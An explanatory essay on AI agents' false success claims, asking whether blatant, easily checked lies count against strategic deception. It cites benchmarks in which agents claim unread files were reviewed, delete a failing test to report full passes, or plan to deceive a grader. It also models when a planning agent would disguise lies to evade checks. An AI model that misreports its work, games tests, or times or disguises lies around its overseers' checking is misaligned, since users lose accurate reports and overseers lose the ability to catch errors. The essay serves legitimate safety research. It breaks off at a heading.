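# Easily checked false success claims as evidence against strategic AI deception

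## What a false success claim is, and the argument from how easily it is checked

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that makes tool calls to run code, read files or operate applications, then reports to the user what it did. Some of these reports are false. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to fix a bug and check the fix against the project's tests. The agent edits the code and starts the test runner, which crashes before running any tests, but the agent writes "all tests pass".

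Anyone who scrolled up would see the crash. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about how to interpret such an easily checked false claim. They have long worried that an advanced AI might deliberately deceive people as part of a plan, and false reports of finished work look at first sight like early examples. One argument against that reading is that the reports are too clumsy. A system that set out to deceive would have picked a lie with some chance of going undetected, so a careless "all tests pass" looks more like a habit left over from training.

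An agent's transcript, or log, is the full record of its work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says this includes the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and whatever the tools returned. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves the system in. A travel-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. A grader is the program, other model or person that scores the agent's work in training or testing.

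A false success claim is a report of finished or successful work that the transcript or the state of the system contradicts. It has no agreed name in the literature. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses "false success" for customer-service agents that claim in their closing message to have completed an action, such as a refund, when they had not, and contrasts this with "honest failure", where the agent admits that it could not do the job. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a large collection of agent tests, has a category called "False Success Claim", but it covers a more innocent case, in which the agent ran a check it had devised itself, saw a good result, and was wrong.

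### Three grades of checkability

The crash is the easiest kind of case to expose, because the agent's own transcript contradicts the claim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests around such cases in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They say an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in its own context contradicts. Their standard example is an agent claiming to have read a file it never opened. The definition doesn't consider the agent's intent or the quality of its work. To apply it, they asked agents to review sets of files, then searched the tool output for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if even one such line appeared, so the measure favors the agent. They also distinguish overclaiming from hallucination, which is judged against the input or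 knowledge of the world, and from the behavior in studies of scheming, where experimenters give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide.

Other false claims are consistent with everything in the transcript, so exposing them takes a fresh test run. Suppose the runner had worked and the agent's own tests had passed, but the project's full test suite would still have failed. "All tests pass" would then be false, even though it matched what the agent saw. Such cases are common. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which coding agents add features to software stage by stage, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages then passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing its own tests was very weak evidence that an agent's code would pass the hidden ones.

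*Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults in running systems, contains a cleaner demonstration. In a modified database task, an outside process that the agent could not reach reintroduced the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs the agent still reported the fault resolved. In all 11, it had first made a test write that succeeded in the short time before the fault returned. *Incident-Arena* describes these as over-confident reports following a check that briefly succeeded. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

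Other claims can be exposed only if an expert redoes the work. If the task had been a market study, no error message or test would settle whether "the analysis is complete" was true. Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive.

A false success claim is blatant if one look at the transcript or one test run would expose it. It is disguised if its wording, or made-up evidence behind it, would let it pass a check the user is likely to make. Whether a claim counts as disguised can therefore depend on which check is likely. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of agents that mend broken software tests, describes an agent that failed several times to repair one test, removed it from the suite, and reported the job completed with a 100% pass rate. A user who reran the suite would find nothing wrong unless they also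 read the log, which shows the deletion.

Whether a false success claim suggests deception depends more on where the contrary evidence was than on how quickly somebody could have found it. An honest mistake is the obvious explanation unless the evidence was in the agent's context, the text available to the model as it writes, in which case an honest mistake is hard to believe. The failed stages in *FeatureArc* and the 11 reports in *Incident-Arena* therefore have no bearing on the argument, although a later check exposed all of them. Even a contradiction in the log may not have reached the main agent, because agents often hand parts of a job to subagents and the main agent may see only their summaries. Smyth and colleagues cite an admission by Anthropic that its model Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The kind of evidence also matters, since a crash leaves an error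 message, but an unopened file leaves only a gap in the record, which a model could lose track of during a long task.

### Habit, local gain and long-term plans

Suppose the error message was there and the agent still wrote "all tests pass." On the habit account, the agent learned to write this by default because coding tasks in training tended to end with a similar line, and it did not consider whether anyone would catch the false claim. On the planning account, the agent made the claim because it expected to gain by misleading.

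In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind draw much the same distinction, using terms adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a stick. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may be showing conditioned deception. It may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without having any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs deceives tactically, in order to influence what someone else believes. Conditioned and tactical deception can be hard to tell apart from outside, so the researchers suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that points to conditioning. The corresponding test for the agent is whether it would still write "all tests pass" when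 it had reason to think that somebody would open the log.

Smith and colleagues credit a system with a belief to the extent that doing so predicts its behavior, so saying that an agent "expects" something does not require a theory of machine consciousness. If the planning account is right, changing what the agent expects, in this sense, should change its report. Smith and colleagues doubt this test can be run cleanly on language models. A model's apparent beliefs shift with the wording of the prompt, and researchers do not know what drives, if any, to attribute to it, so an observer has to infer both from behavior alone. Agents may be somewhat better subjects than chatbots because they also take actions, which can contradict what they say.

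A planning agent may expect a local or a long-term gain. The local gain is approval for the current task. Reward-seeking, in which an agent's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, can lead to this kind of planning. For example, an agent that believed its grader read only final messages would have a reason to write "all tests pass" after a crash. The long-term gain is keeping people's trust for some later aim, such as wider access to a company's systems. AI safety researchers call it scheming when an AI uses strategic deception to get around the evaluations and controls that people have placed on it.

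The classic picture of the long-term planner comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which imagines an AI that behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and more so as it grows smarter. Its developers test it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), get excellent results, and release it. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world by its own criteria. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. This can happen when an AI strategically decides to cooperate until it has built up its strength. While it is weak, such an AI has every reason to keep its record clean, because its plan depends on that record persuading people to trust it. An agent that claims its tests passed directly beneath a crash message risks that trust for one bug fix, which is not how a long-term planner would be expected to behave.

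### The argument and who holds it

The argument from checkability seems to have no standard statement. Its parts appear as remarks in work on other subjects, and the numbered version here is pieced together from those remarks.

1. Most of the false success claims that people have observed are blatant. (Audits that compare reports with logs, on benchmarks and in real use, test this premise.)
2. An agent that planned to mislead would avoid claims in which it expected someone to catch it, or would disguise them. (Experiments that change the checking, or the agent's beliefs about the grader, test this one. Chains of thought and measurements of a model's internal activity also bear on it, since planning might show there directly.)
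3. So most observed false success claims do not come from planning. (Studies of training bear on this conclusion from another side: they can show whether a habit would produce the claims unaided.)

Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, come closest to asserting the whole argument. They grant that current models oversell their work and claim completion too early. But they say that a model acts abashed when caught and then does it again, whereas a person would typically dissemble or get defensive. They infer that the models lack a coherent motive to deceive. Their evidence is how models behave after being caught, rather than the choice of an easily exposed lie, but both arguments assume that a real deceiver would work harder to avoid being found out. Greenblatt, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), published by the safety organization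 Redwood Research, also suspects "subconscious" drives rather than coherent misaligned goals.

Smith and colleagues state the premise about how a planner would behave in almost the same words, and they also raise an objection to it. They asked Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, a question about viruses, in a prompt stating that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. The model was told to reply with one letter, but it often gave a wrong letter and then explained, in the same reply, that it was trying to disrupt the user's goal. Smith and colleagues think intentional deception is unlikely here, because a model bent on deceiving would not "blab like this". But they concede that the episode could also show incompetence, in a model that "wants" to deceive and cannot hold back its disclaimer. The same doubt applies to the crash, since a blatant lie may come from a planner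 that plans badly. The argument therefore gets stronger as agents become more capable, provided that their lies stay blatant.

A stranger objection comes from Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn, in which an AI might malfunction on purpose in some interesting or reassuring way so that the engineers who study the failure trust the next system more. A harmless-looking, easily caught falsehood could in principle serve that end, so the premise is not logically necessary. But this explanation requires a strong assumption, that the agent predicted what engineers would infer from its errors, and a bare "all tests pass" is no evidence that it did.

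The argument's conclusion also holds at most for false claims that people have caught. Blatant ones are the easiest to catch, so a count of known cases will understate the disguised ones by an unknown amount. Disguise also doesn't establish that a model planned to deceive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarize loan applications, with rewards that favored certain nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavored applicants in more critical language. Smith and colleagues would guess that this concealment is a reflex from training, with no scheme behind it.

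The largest gap in the argument is that a claim can be easy to check without anyone checking it. The premise about planners concerns lies that the agent expects someone to catch, but a blatant lie is only one that a check would catch. The checking rate is the probability that someone compares a given report with the transcript or the result. When this rate is low, a blatant lie can benefit the agent. How low it has to be depends on how much the agent gains from the lie and how much it loses if exposed. An agent protecting its reputation for a later purpose loses far more from exposure than one seeking a single approval.

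## What habit and planning each predict when checking is rare

An agent that has failed to fix a bug can admit the failure or claim success. Let B be what the agent gains if the user believes the false claim, L what it loses if the user catches it, and q the checking rate. Admitting failure counts as zero, so B and L measure how much better or worse the agent does than if it had been honest. A blatant lie works only if nobody checks, so its average value is

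(1 − q)B − qL, which equals B − q(B + L).

Lying benefits the agent on average when q, the chance that a user checks the report, is below B/(B + L), where B is the gain from an undetected lie and L is the loss from exposure. If the loss is four times the gain, the break-even checking rate is 1/5. A planning agent that expected users to check fewer than one report in five would then do better, on average, to write "all tests pass" under a crash message than to mention the crash. This possibility is the main objection to treating easily checked false claims as evidence against strategic deception.

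The result depends a good deal on how people treat honest failure. If an agent earned half credit for explaining what had gone wrong, B would fall to 0.5 and L would rise to 4.5, which would halve the break-even rate to 0.1. If a grader instead gave zero for unfinished work whether or not the agent lied about it, L would be zero, and a blatant lie would raise the agent's expected score at any checking rate below 1.

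### From crime to inspection games

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. The offender gains an income Y and, with probability p, receives a punishment f. For someone indifferent to risk, the offense is worth Y − pf. The same formula gives the value of a blatant lie, with B as the income, q as the probability, and B + L as the punishment, because an agent that the user catches loses the gain and also incurs the penalty. Becker also reports a common view among judges that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence. The same holds for the lying agent. At q = 0.1 and L = 4, a blatant lie is worth 0.5. Doubling the penalty L reduces that to 0.1, while doubling the checking rate q reduces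 it to zero.

Becker holds that offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motives, and his theory does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation". That creates a difficulty here, because a formula about incentives can fit behavior that involves no deliberation. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If false claims scored well because graders seldom checked them, the model could learn a habit that looks calculated. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives a comparable threshold for rewards in training.

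A habit reflects how often graders checked during training, whereas a planner's choice depends on how often it expects people to check now. Finding false claims where checks are rare is therefore not enough to distinguish the two. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, reports that agents mostly oversell their work on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. A planner would behave that way, but so would an agent whose habit formed on tasks its graders could not check either.

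Becker's offender faces a fixed probability of conviction, but users can change how often they check. Game theorists study this situation with inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes these as models of an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee with an incentive to break the rules, with applications from arms control to fare evasion. The inspector prefers not to inspect someone who complies, and the inspectee prefers to comply when an inspection is coming, so neither can settle on one fixed choice. *Recursive Inspection Games* studies games played over many periods. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a simple single-round version whose only equilibrium has both players choosing at random, so some inspections and some violations always occur.

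Suppose that a check takes a user one minute and that she loses twenty minutes to each undetected lie. She should check every success report if more than 5% are false, and none if fewer are. The agent is indifferent between lying and admitting failure when q, the share of success reports she checks, is 0.2. In equilibrium, therefore, 5% of success reports are false and the user checks 20% of all success reports. We should then expect planning agents to keep telling a small number of blatant lies to users who want to save time. Real users may never reach that equilibrium, since many don't know how often their agents misreport.

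An inspector does better by committing to a random schedule in advance. In von Stengel's model, the inspectee then complies as long as any inspections remain. The equivalent for agents would be an announced audit of, say, a quarter of all reports. If agents believed the announcement, a planner with B = 1 and L = 4 would stop telling blatant lies, while an agent acting from habit would continue telling them.

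### When disguise is worth its cost

The planner might not become honest, though, because it can also change what a check would find. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that claims a download succeeded but returns a fabricated file. A user who looked in the folder would find a file, so only someone who read the log or knew what the file should contain would discover the lie.

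Let c be the cost of the disguise, including the extra work and any added risk from faking evidence. A check always exposes a blatant lie, but it exposes a disguised one only with probability d. If four out of five users who check do no more than look in the folder, d is 0.2. A disguised lie is then worth B − qd(B + L) − c. Subtracting the value of a blatant lie shows that disguise is the better choice only when

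q(1 − d)(B + L) > c.

The left side is the expected loss that the disguise prevents. When few people check, that loss is small, so even a very good disguise may not be worth making. The table shows this for two checking rates and two levels of effort to make the disguise, with B = 1, L = 4 and d = 0.2.

| Checking rate | Blatant lie | Disguised lie, c = 0.3 | Disguised lie, c = 0.6 | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
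| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

At a checking rate of 0.05, the blatant lie is the planner's best option at either level of disguise effort, c. At 0.5 it is the worst option, and the planner disguises the lie if c is low and admits failure if c is high. With c = 0.3, blatant lies are best up to a checking rate of 0.075, disguised lies from there to 0.7, and honesty above that. Once c reaches (1 − d)B, which is 0.8 here, disguise is never the best option, and the planner switches directly from blatant lies to honesty at the original break-even rate of 0.2.

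A more capable agent can presumably fake evidence with less effort. On the planning account, the share of blatant lies should therefore fall as agents improve, even if users check no more often than before. The habit account gives no reason to expect this decline unless training starts to reward disguise.

Harsher penalties can also push a planner toward disguise. In *Detection Avoidance* (2006), a study of how offenders hide evidence, Sanchirico argues that punishing a violation discourages it but also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on avoiding detection. Sanchirico cites a 1990 paper by the economist Arun Malik as an early exploration of this. In the example with q = 0.05 and c = 0.3, raising L from 4 to 9 doubles the expected loss that disguise prevents, from 0.2 to 0.4. The lie is still worth telling, but disguising it now gives a higher expected gain (0.6 against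 0.5). A company that punished exposed lies more severely without checking more reports could therefore make a planning agent harder to catch.

The easiest way to deceive someone is often to leave something out. Researchers at Anthropic note that lie detectors can score only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. An agent that had read half the files could list the bugs it found and not mention the unread files. Nothing in its report would conflict with the log, and many users would assume that the review was complete. Adding "I read every file" increases the risk of getting caught and may not make the report much more convincing. Such a claim is therefore some evidence against planning when omission would have worked as well, but not when the user has asked directly what the agent read.

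### Long-term plans and single runs

An agent that wants approval for one task might get no more than a bad rating if it is caught, but an agent with a long-term plan could lose the chance to carry it out. Von Stengel analyzes a game with a similar risk, in which the inspectee may violate several times for different rewards. One application is stealing nuclear material in stages, where the largest reward comes when the thief has enough for a bomb. An inspection that catches any theft ends the game, so a thief caught early gets none of the later rewards. Von Stengel suggests the same structure may fit other settings where a known violator comes under much tighter surveillance.

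Suppose an agent values the access it hopes to win later 99 times as much as approval for a bug fix, and one exposed lie would end its chance of getting that access. L is then 99, and the break-even checking rate drops from 20% to 1%. At a checking rate of 5%, a blatant lie is worth −4 on average. Even a disguised lie, with c = 0.3 and d = 0.2, is worth −0.3, so the agent does best to admit that the bug is still there.

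Economists have modeled the value of such a clean record. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain. The other party benefits from giving consistently accurate information until it can gain more by exploiting its reputation. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a patient player who announces an intended action to one short-term opponent after another. They find conditions under which a reputation for honesty can secure the player a high payoff. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt applies similar reasoning to AIs that scheme for later power. Such an AI would have reason to do whatever training rewards, and to look as good as possible in most other settings.

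The obvious objection is that a single run of a model has no reputation to protect. It starts with a prompt, ends with a report, and often leaves no memory of either. By the time the user finds the crash message, the run may already be over, so a penalty would have no effect on it.

The objection holds for an agent that cares only about the current task. Its L is close to zero, so it gains on average from lying even if users check nine reports in ten, and rare checking is no longer needed to explain blatant lies. This also means that blatant lies that continue after the checking rate rises from 5% to 90% are weaker evidence of habit than they seemed, because a planner that loses almost nothing when caught would keep telling them too. Disguise would help such an agent only if c were below 0.72, the expected loss that disguise prevents at the higher rate. An experimenter could avoid this problem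 by having someone check every report before the agent gets any credit. A blatant lie would then gain the agent nothing, and a planner that understood the arrangement would have no reason to tell one.

The objection fails for a long-term plan, which needs later runs to succeed. All copies of a model share its reputation, and a developer who learns that one copy lies can retrain or restrict all of them. Exposure also becomes nearly certain as the lies add up. If copies of a model told 100 blatant lies and each had a 5% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one being caught would be about 99.4%.

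In some game-theoretic analyses of games with a known end, no player builds a reputation, because it would be worthless in the last round and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to one such game, which was enough to make reputation worth building. People who deploy AI models are also uncertain about what goals the models have, so they have good reason to treat one run as evidence about the others. An agent that ignored this would have to care only about its own run, which would make its planning local. The single-run objection therefore strengthens local planning as an explanation of blatant lies but does little to support the idea that they serve a long-term plan.

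### How far one blatant lie should shift the odds

Under Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false success claim is blatant 90% of the time if it comes from habit and 10% of the time if it comes from a planner worried about exposure. An observer who starts with even odds and then sees one blatant false claim should assign a 90% probability to habit (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1)).

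If the planner expects few checks and therefore tells blatant lies 70% of the time, seeing one raises the probability of habit from 50% to only 56% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). A disguised lie would be stronger evidence. Habit would produce one 10% of the time and the planner 30%, so seeing one would raise the probability of planning from 50% to 75%. This assumes that habit rarely leads to disguise, which would be wrong if training had rewarded disguise.

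The original argument still works against some planners, depending on what they want. Suppose habit, local planning and long-term planning are equally likely at first, and produce blatant lies 90%, 70% and 10% of the time. After one blatant lie, the probability of habit is 53%, local planning 41% and long-term planning 6%. The lie makes long-term planning, the account that worries safety researchers most, unlikely, but leaves the other two close in probability.

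Many blatant lies from the same model may be weaker evidence for habit than their number suggests. If the planner's 70% is the chance that it believes nobody checks, that one belief would explain a thousand blatant lies as easily as one. The starting odds also matter. One claim in the online discussion of the Redwood Research essay is that current AIs do not actively model their training process and act to get high reward from it. Anyone who accepts that claim would already think habit much more likely than planning, so a blatant lie would add little to the case for habit.

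### Why the known cases lean blatant

These calculations start from a lie that somebody has found, and people find some kinds of lies more often than others. Suppose agents tell 50 blatant lies and 50 disguised ones. If people find 80% of the blatant lies and 10% of the disguised ones, they find 40 and 5 respectively. Blatant lies then make up 89% of the lies found but only half of those told.

If 95% of the detected lies were blatant, the same detection rates would imply that about 70% of all lies were. But nobody knows the true detection rates, because nobody knows how many disguised lies went undetected. AI reviewers may not help much. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes write-ups that persuaded AI reviewers of achievements that had not happened, occasionally even when the reviewers had instructions to look for that kind of cheating.

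How people search for lies also affects what they can infer from a blatant one. Suppose an auditor reads one agent's logs until a lie turns up. If the agent is a planner that disguises nine lies in ten, the auditor would find 8 blatant lies and 9 disguised ones out of every 100 told, so the first lie found would be blatant 47% of the time. If the agent lies from habit and disguises one lie in ten, the figure is 99%. If habit and planning were equally likely beforehand, a blatant first lie would raise the probability of habit to 68%, rather than the 90% in the first calculation, even though the planner is equally wary of exposure in both.

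A drop in exposed lies is just as hard to interpret. Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extends Malik's analysis and finds that more repressive policies may lead to fewer arrests when offenders can hide. If a company checked more reports and caught fewer lies, its agents might be lying less or hiding better. To tell which, the company would need a sample of tasks where it already knew the truth, so it could count every false claim, including those its usual checks miss.

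### Observations that would separate the two accounts

A change in checking can distinguish habit from planning only if the agent learns of the change. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naive Offenders* separates offenders who always know how strict enforcement is from those who rely on their own impressions unless the authorities reveal it. An agent that has heard nothing about a new audit is like the second group, so if it keeps making false claims, that isn't evidence about whether it plans.

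The form of a lie may indicate whom the agent expects to check it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented documents about what its grader wanted. In one example, the documents described a grader that cared about task completion, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In its chain of thought, the model considered whether the grader would pass the work and noted that the unit tests would fail. It then planned to promise a supervisor never to use the file-editing tool and to use it anyway, which it called "explicit deception". Anyone who read the log would have seen the broken promise at once, so explicit reasoning about a grader can lead to a blatant lie. But the researchers had planted the beliefs behind that reasoning, and one example cannot show how often this happens without planted beliefs.

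Questioning an agent gives only limited evidence about whether it planned a lie. Greenblatt finds that an agent asked "did you complete the full instructions?" will typically say at once that it did not. This immediate confession makes an honest mistake less likely. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its honesty research, where a model's false statement was probably not a simple error if the model answers truthfully once the pressure to lie is gone. But the lie could still have been a reflex, and a planner might also confess because the question suggests that the user is about to check. Greenblatt also found that agents often made excuses to AI reviewers, on whom the excuses often worked, and were much more responsive to even a hint from a human user. That looks like planning for a particular audience, but agents could have learned the same pattern from AI graders in training.

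The amount of missing work can also matter. The planning account predicts that an agent will be more willing to hide a small gap than a large one if the large one is easier to notice. Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed a complete review about as often after reading less than a tenth of the material as after reading nearly all of it. This fits a habit of announcing completion, but it is not strong evidence against planning, because a user who saw only the final report might have noticed neither gap. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, found that false reports of success were common when an agent had made no progress and rare or absent when it had nearly finished. The paper offers two explanations that its benchmark cannot distinguish. The agent may have misjudged the situation, or it may have used the success report as a "default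 exit action", a standard way to end a task.

False claims that gain the agent nothing would be harder to explain as planning. If an agent would get full credit without running an optional check but falsely says it ran the check, B is zero and any risk of exposure makes lying worse than telling the truth. An experimenter would still need to establish that the agent did not expect extra credit for looking thorough.

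| Observation | Would count against habit | Would count against planning |
|---|---|---|
| Response to checking | False claims become rarer or better disguised as soon as the agent learns that someone will check | Blatant claims stay as common when the agent knows that a check is certain and that a lie can gain nothing |
| Fit to what the checker sees | The agent misreports only what the checker cannot see, and adjusts when the checker changes | The agent misreports things it knows the checker will see, although it could have hidden them |
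| Conduct under questioning | The agent defends the claim with new false evidence suited to the questioner | The agent confesses at once, pays a price for the lie, and repeats it on the next task |
| Size of the gap | Claims of completion stop once the gap is large enough for the expected check to reveal it | Claims are equally common for small and large gaps, although the agent knows that only the large ones will show |
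| Detection weighed in reasoning | The agent considers whether anyone will look, and changing its answer changes the report | A model that usually reasons openly about its choices shows no sign of weighing exposure across many false claims |
| Lies that gain nothing | False claims disappear when an honest report would earn just as much | False claims persist although the agent knows that honesty would earn just as much |

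## Benchmarks that compare agents' reports with their logs

The first premise of the argument from checkability is that most observed false success claims are blatant. Benchmarks can test this fairly because researchers log every run and can look for all the false claims, not only the ones users notice. They can also see what evidence the agent had in its context when it wrote its report.

### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

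OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues, consists of five review jobs. Two involve documents. In one, the agent judges whether 240 mathematical proofs are ready for sign-off, and in the other it turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a planning brief. The other three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The largest job fills 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, so those agents had room to read everything.

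Twelve models attempted each job 20 times. The commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts put no pressure on the agent but asked it to say how it had scoped its review. A file counted as touched if the agent or a subagent had read even one line of it. A judge model read each incomplete review and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed to have read everything. When it judged every incomplete review eight times, its verdicts were unanimous for 91% of them.

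Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading (figures are rounded). In the other 19.6%, the agent admitted that the review was incomplete. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single file and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and told the user that it had read all 221, "not a sample".

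The logs contradict both reports, but the first contradiction is easier to spot. Anyone who scrolled through the first log would see almost no reading, while checking the second would take some counting. An agent might also honestly lose track of 46 files in a long job, but is unlikely to lose track of 239 out of 240.

Errors passed on by subagents can't explain most of the false claims either. Opus 5, Gemini and the three GPT-5.6 models never delegated work in the main test, yet produced 164 of the 409 explicit false claims. Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 delegated often, but 63 of their 87 explicit false claims came from runs without subagents.

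The most informative result is that agents claimed a complete review about as often after reading less than a tenth of the material as after reading nearly all of it. The habit account predicts this, but a planner's behavior would depend on the check it expects. If a user picked one file at random and searched the log for it, that check would expose Sonnet 5's claim 99.6% of the time and Opus 5's claim 21% of the time. A planner that expected even this check should claim full coverage far more often when it has read most of the files.

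The result is therefore evidence against planners that expect some checking, but it is weak evidence about those that expect none. Even the first conclusion needs some caution, because an agent that has read one proof in 240 also has more to hide. Admitting this would mean admitting that it hasn't done the job, so the larger gain from lying could offset the larger risk. The comparison also pools different jobs. Agents read least in the two document jobs, and the rate of false claims varied a lot between jobs, so the rate could change with how much agents read within each job even though it is flat overall.

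For a model that plans its deception with the log in mind, leaving the gap out of a report is safer than making an explicit false claim about it. Grok 4.6 left the gap out in 54 runs and made an explicit false claim in only 8, while the three Claude models made 123 explicit false claims and left the gap out 15 times. Although the prompt asked about scope, Grok's reports show that a model could answer vaguely, so the Claude models' explicit false claims are still some evidence against such planning.

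Some of the omissions are nearly disguised by true statements. In one release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. A user who compared the sentence with the log would find the compile command and might not check further. An agent could write such a sentence to mislead, or only to describe its work as favorably as it could.

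Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 tests in which they either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring subagents cut explicit false claims from 34.5% of all runs to 16.3%, largely because more reviews were complete. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so the agents were no more open about what was missing.

The researchers planted between one and four serious defects in each job, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file and 42.0% for those that skipped files without saying so. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but they had warned their users. For an agent that deceives strategically, missed defects add a later risk of being caught, because a user who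 discovers leaked card numbers after a "full" audit has good reason to check the log.

These rates describe long, tedious reviews rather than agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also can't rule out that some agents recognized a test and behaved differently.

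### Error messages and silent gaps

Agents seem to report failures much more honestly when they have seen an error message and nothing in the prompt discourages this. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which a tool call has already failed, for example because a page timed out or an attachment is missing. The model sees the user's request and the error before it replies. The researchers scored 3,600 replies from six models by hand.

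Without special instructions, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that the failed tool couldn't support. But in the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the false claims came mostly from two kinds of prompt. One kind forced the model to choose between fixed answers and produced false claims 85% of the time. The other pressed the model to conceal the failure. When the wording was neutral, the rate was close to zero.

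A forced choice leaves no obvious place to write "the tool failed", and a model that hides a failure on request is at least partly following instructions, so neither case shows much about lies that an agent tells unprompted. The neutral result is harder to dismiss, and simple versions of both accounts have difficulty explaining it. An error message just above the reply should not stop models that announce success by default at the end of every task, or models that plan to win approval and assume that nobody will check.

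The simplest defense of both accounts is that the tasks are short. Most tasks in *Failure-Transparent Agents* take one step, so the error is the last thing the model reads before it replies, whereas in a long task it may be hundreds of steps back. Zhu and colleagues also used different tasks for the different kinds of prompt, so they can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the wording. They report no second, independent scoring of the replies.

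Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper split with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had the model look up a value, such as an account balance, with a tool that returned nothing usable. When the tool returned an explicit error, the model never misreported the result under their standard prompt. When the tool returned the status "ok" with the value redacted, the model misreported it 45.3% of the time. The researchers count a reply as a fabrication even if it only repeats a garbled string like "#Zx!!" as the customer's balance, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do.

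Misreports across all kinds of failure fell from 14.10% to 0.87% when the model was also instructed to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. The model could evidently recognize most of the failures once it had to classify them. Without the instruction, it often seems to have answered without checking whether the retrieval had worked, which looks more like inattention than a calculated lie.

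*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern, which it attributes to "silent ingestion", where an agent accepts bad data as good when it first sees it and builds an answer on it. Agents fabricated mostly after partial or misleading results. They fabricated in 11–15% of cases after flat refusals, such as a denied permission, and in only 7.0% of cases when they retried a visibly failing call three or more times. An agent that overlooked a redacted value may simply have made a mistake, even though the log would expose the error immediately.

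If agents were merely inattentive, they would sometimes understate their work, but that seems to be rare. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure did. Four of the nine said code worked when its final version had never been run. The numbers are small, but they suggest a bias toward claiming success on top of any carelessness, which both habit and planning would predict.

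### When the agent fabricates a file

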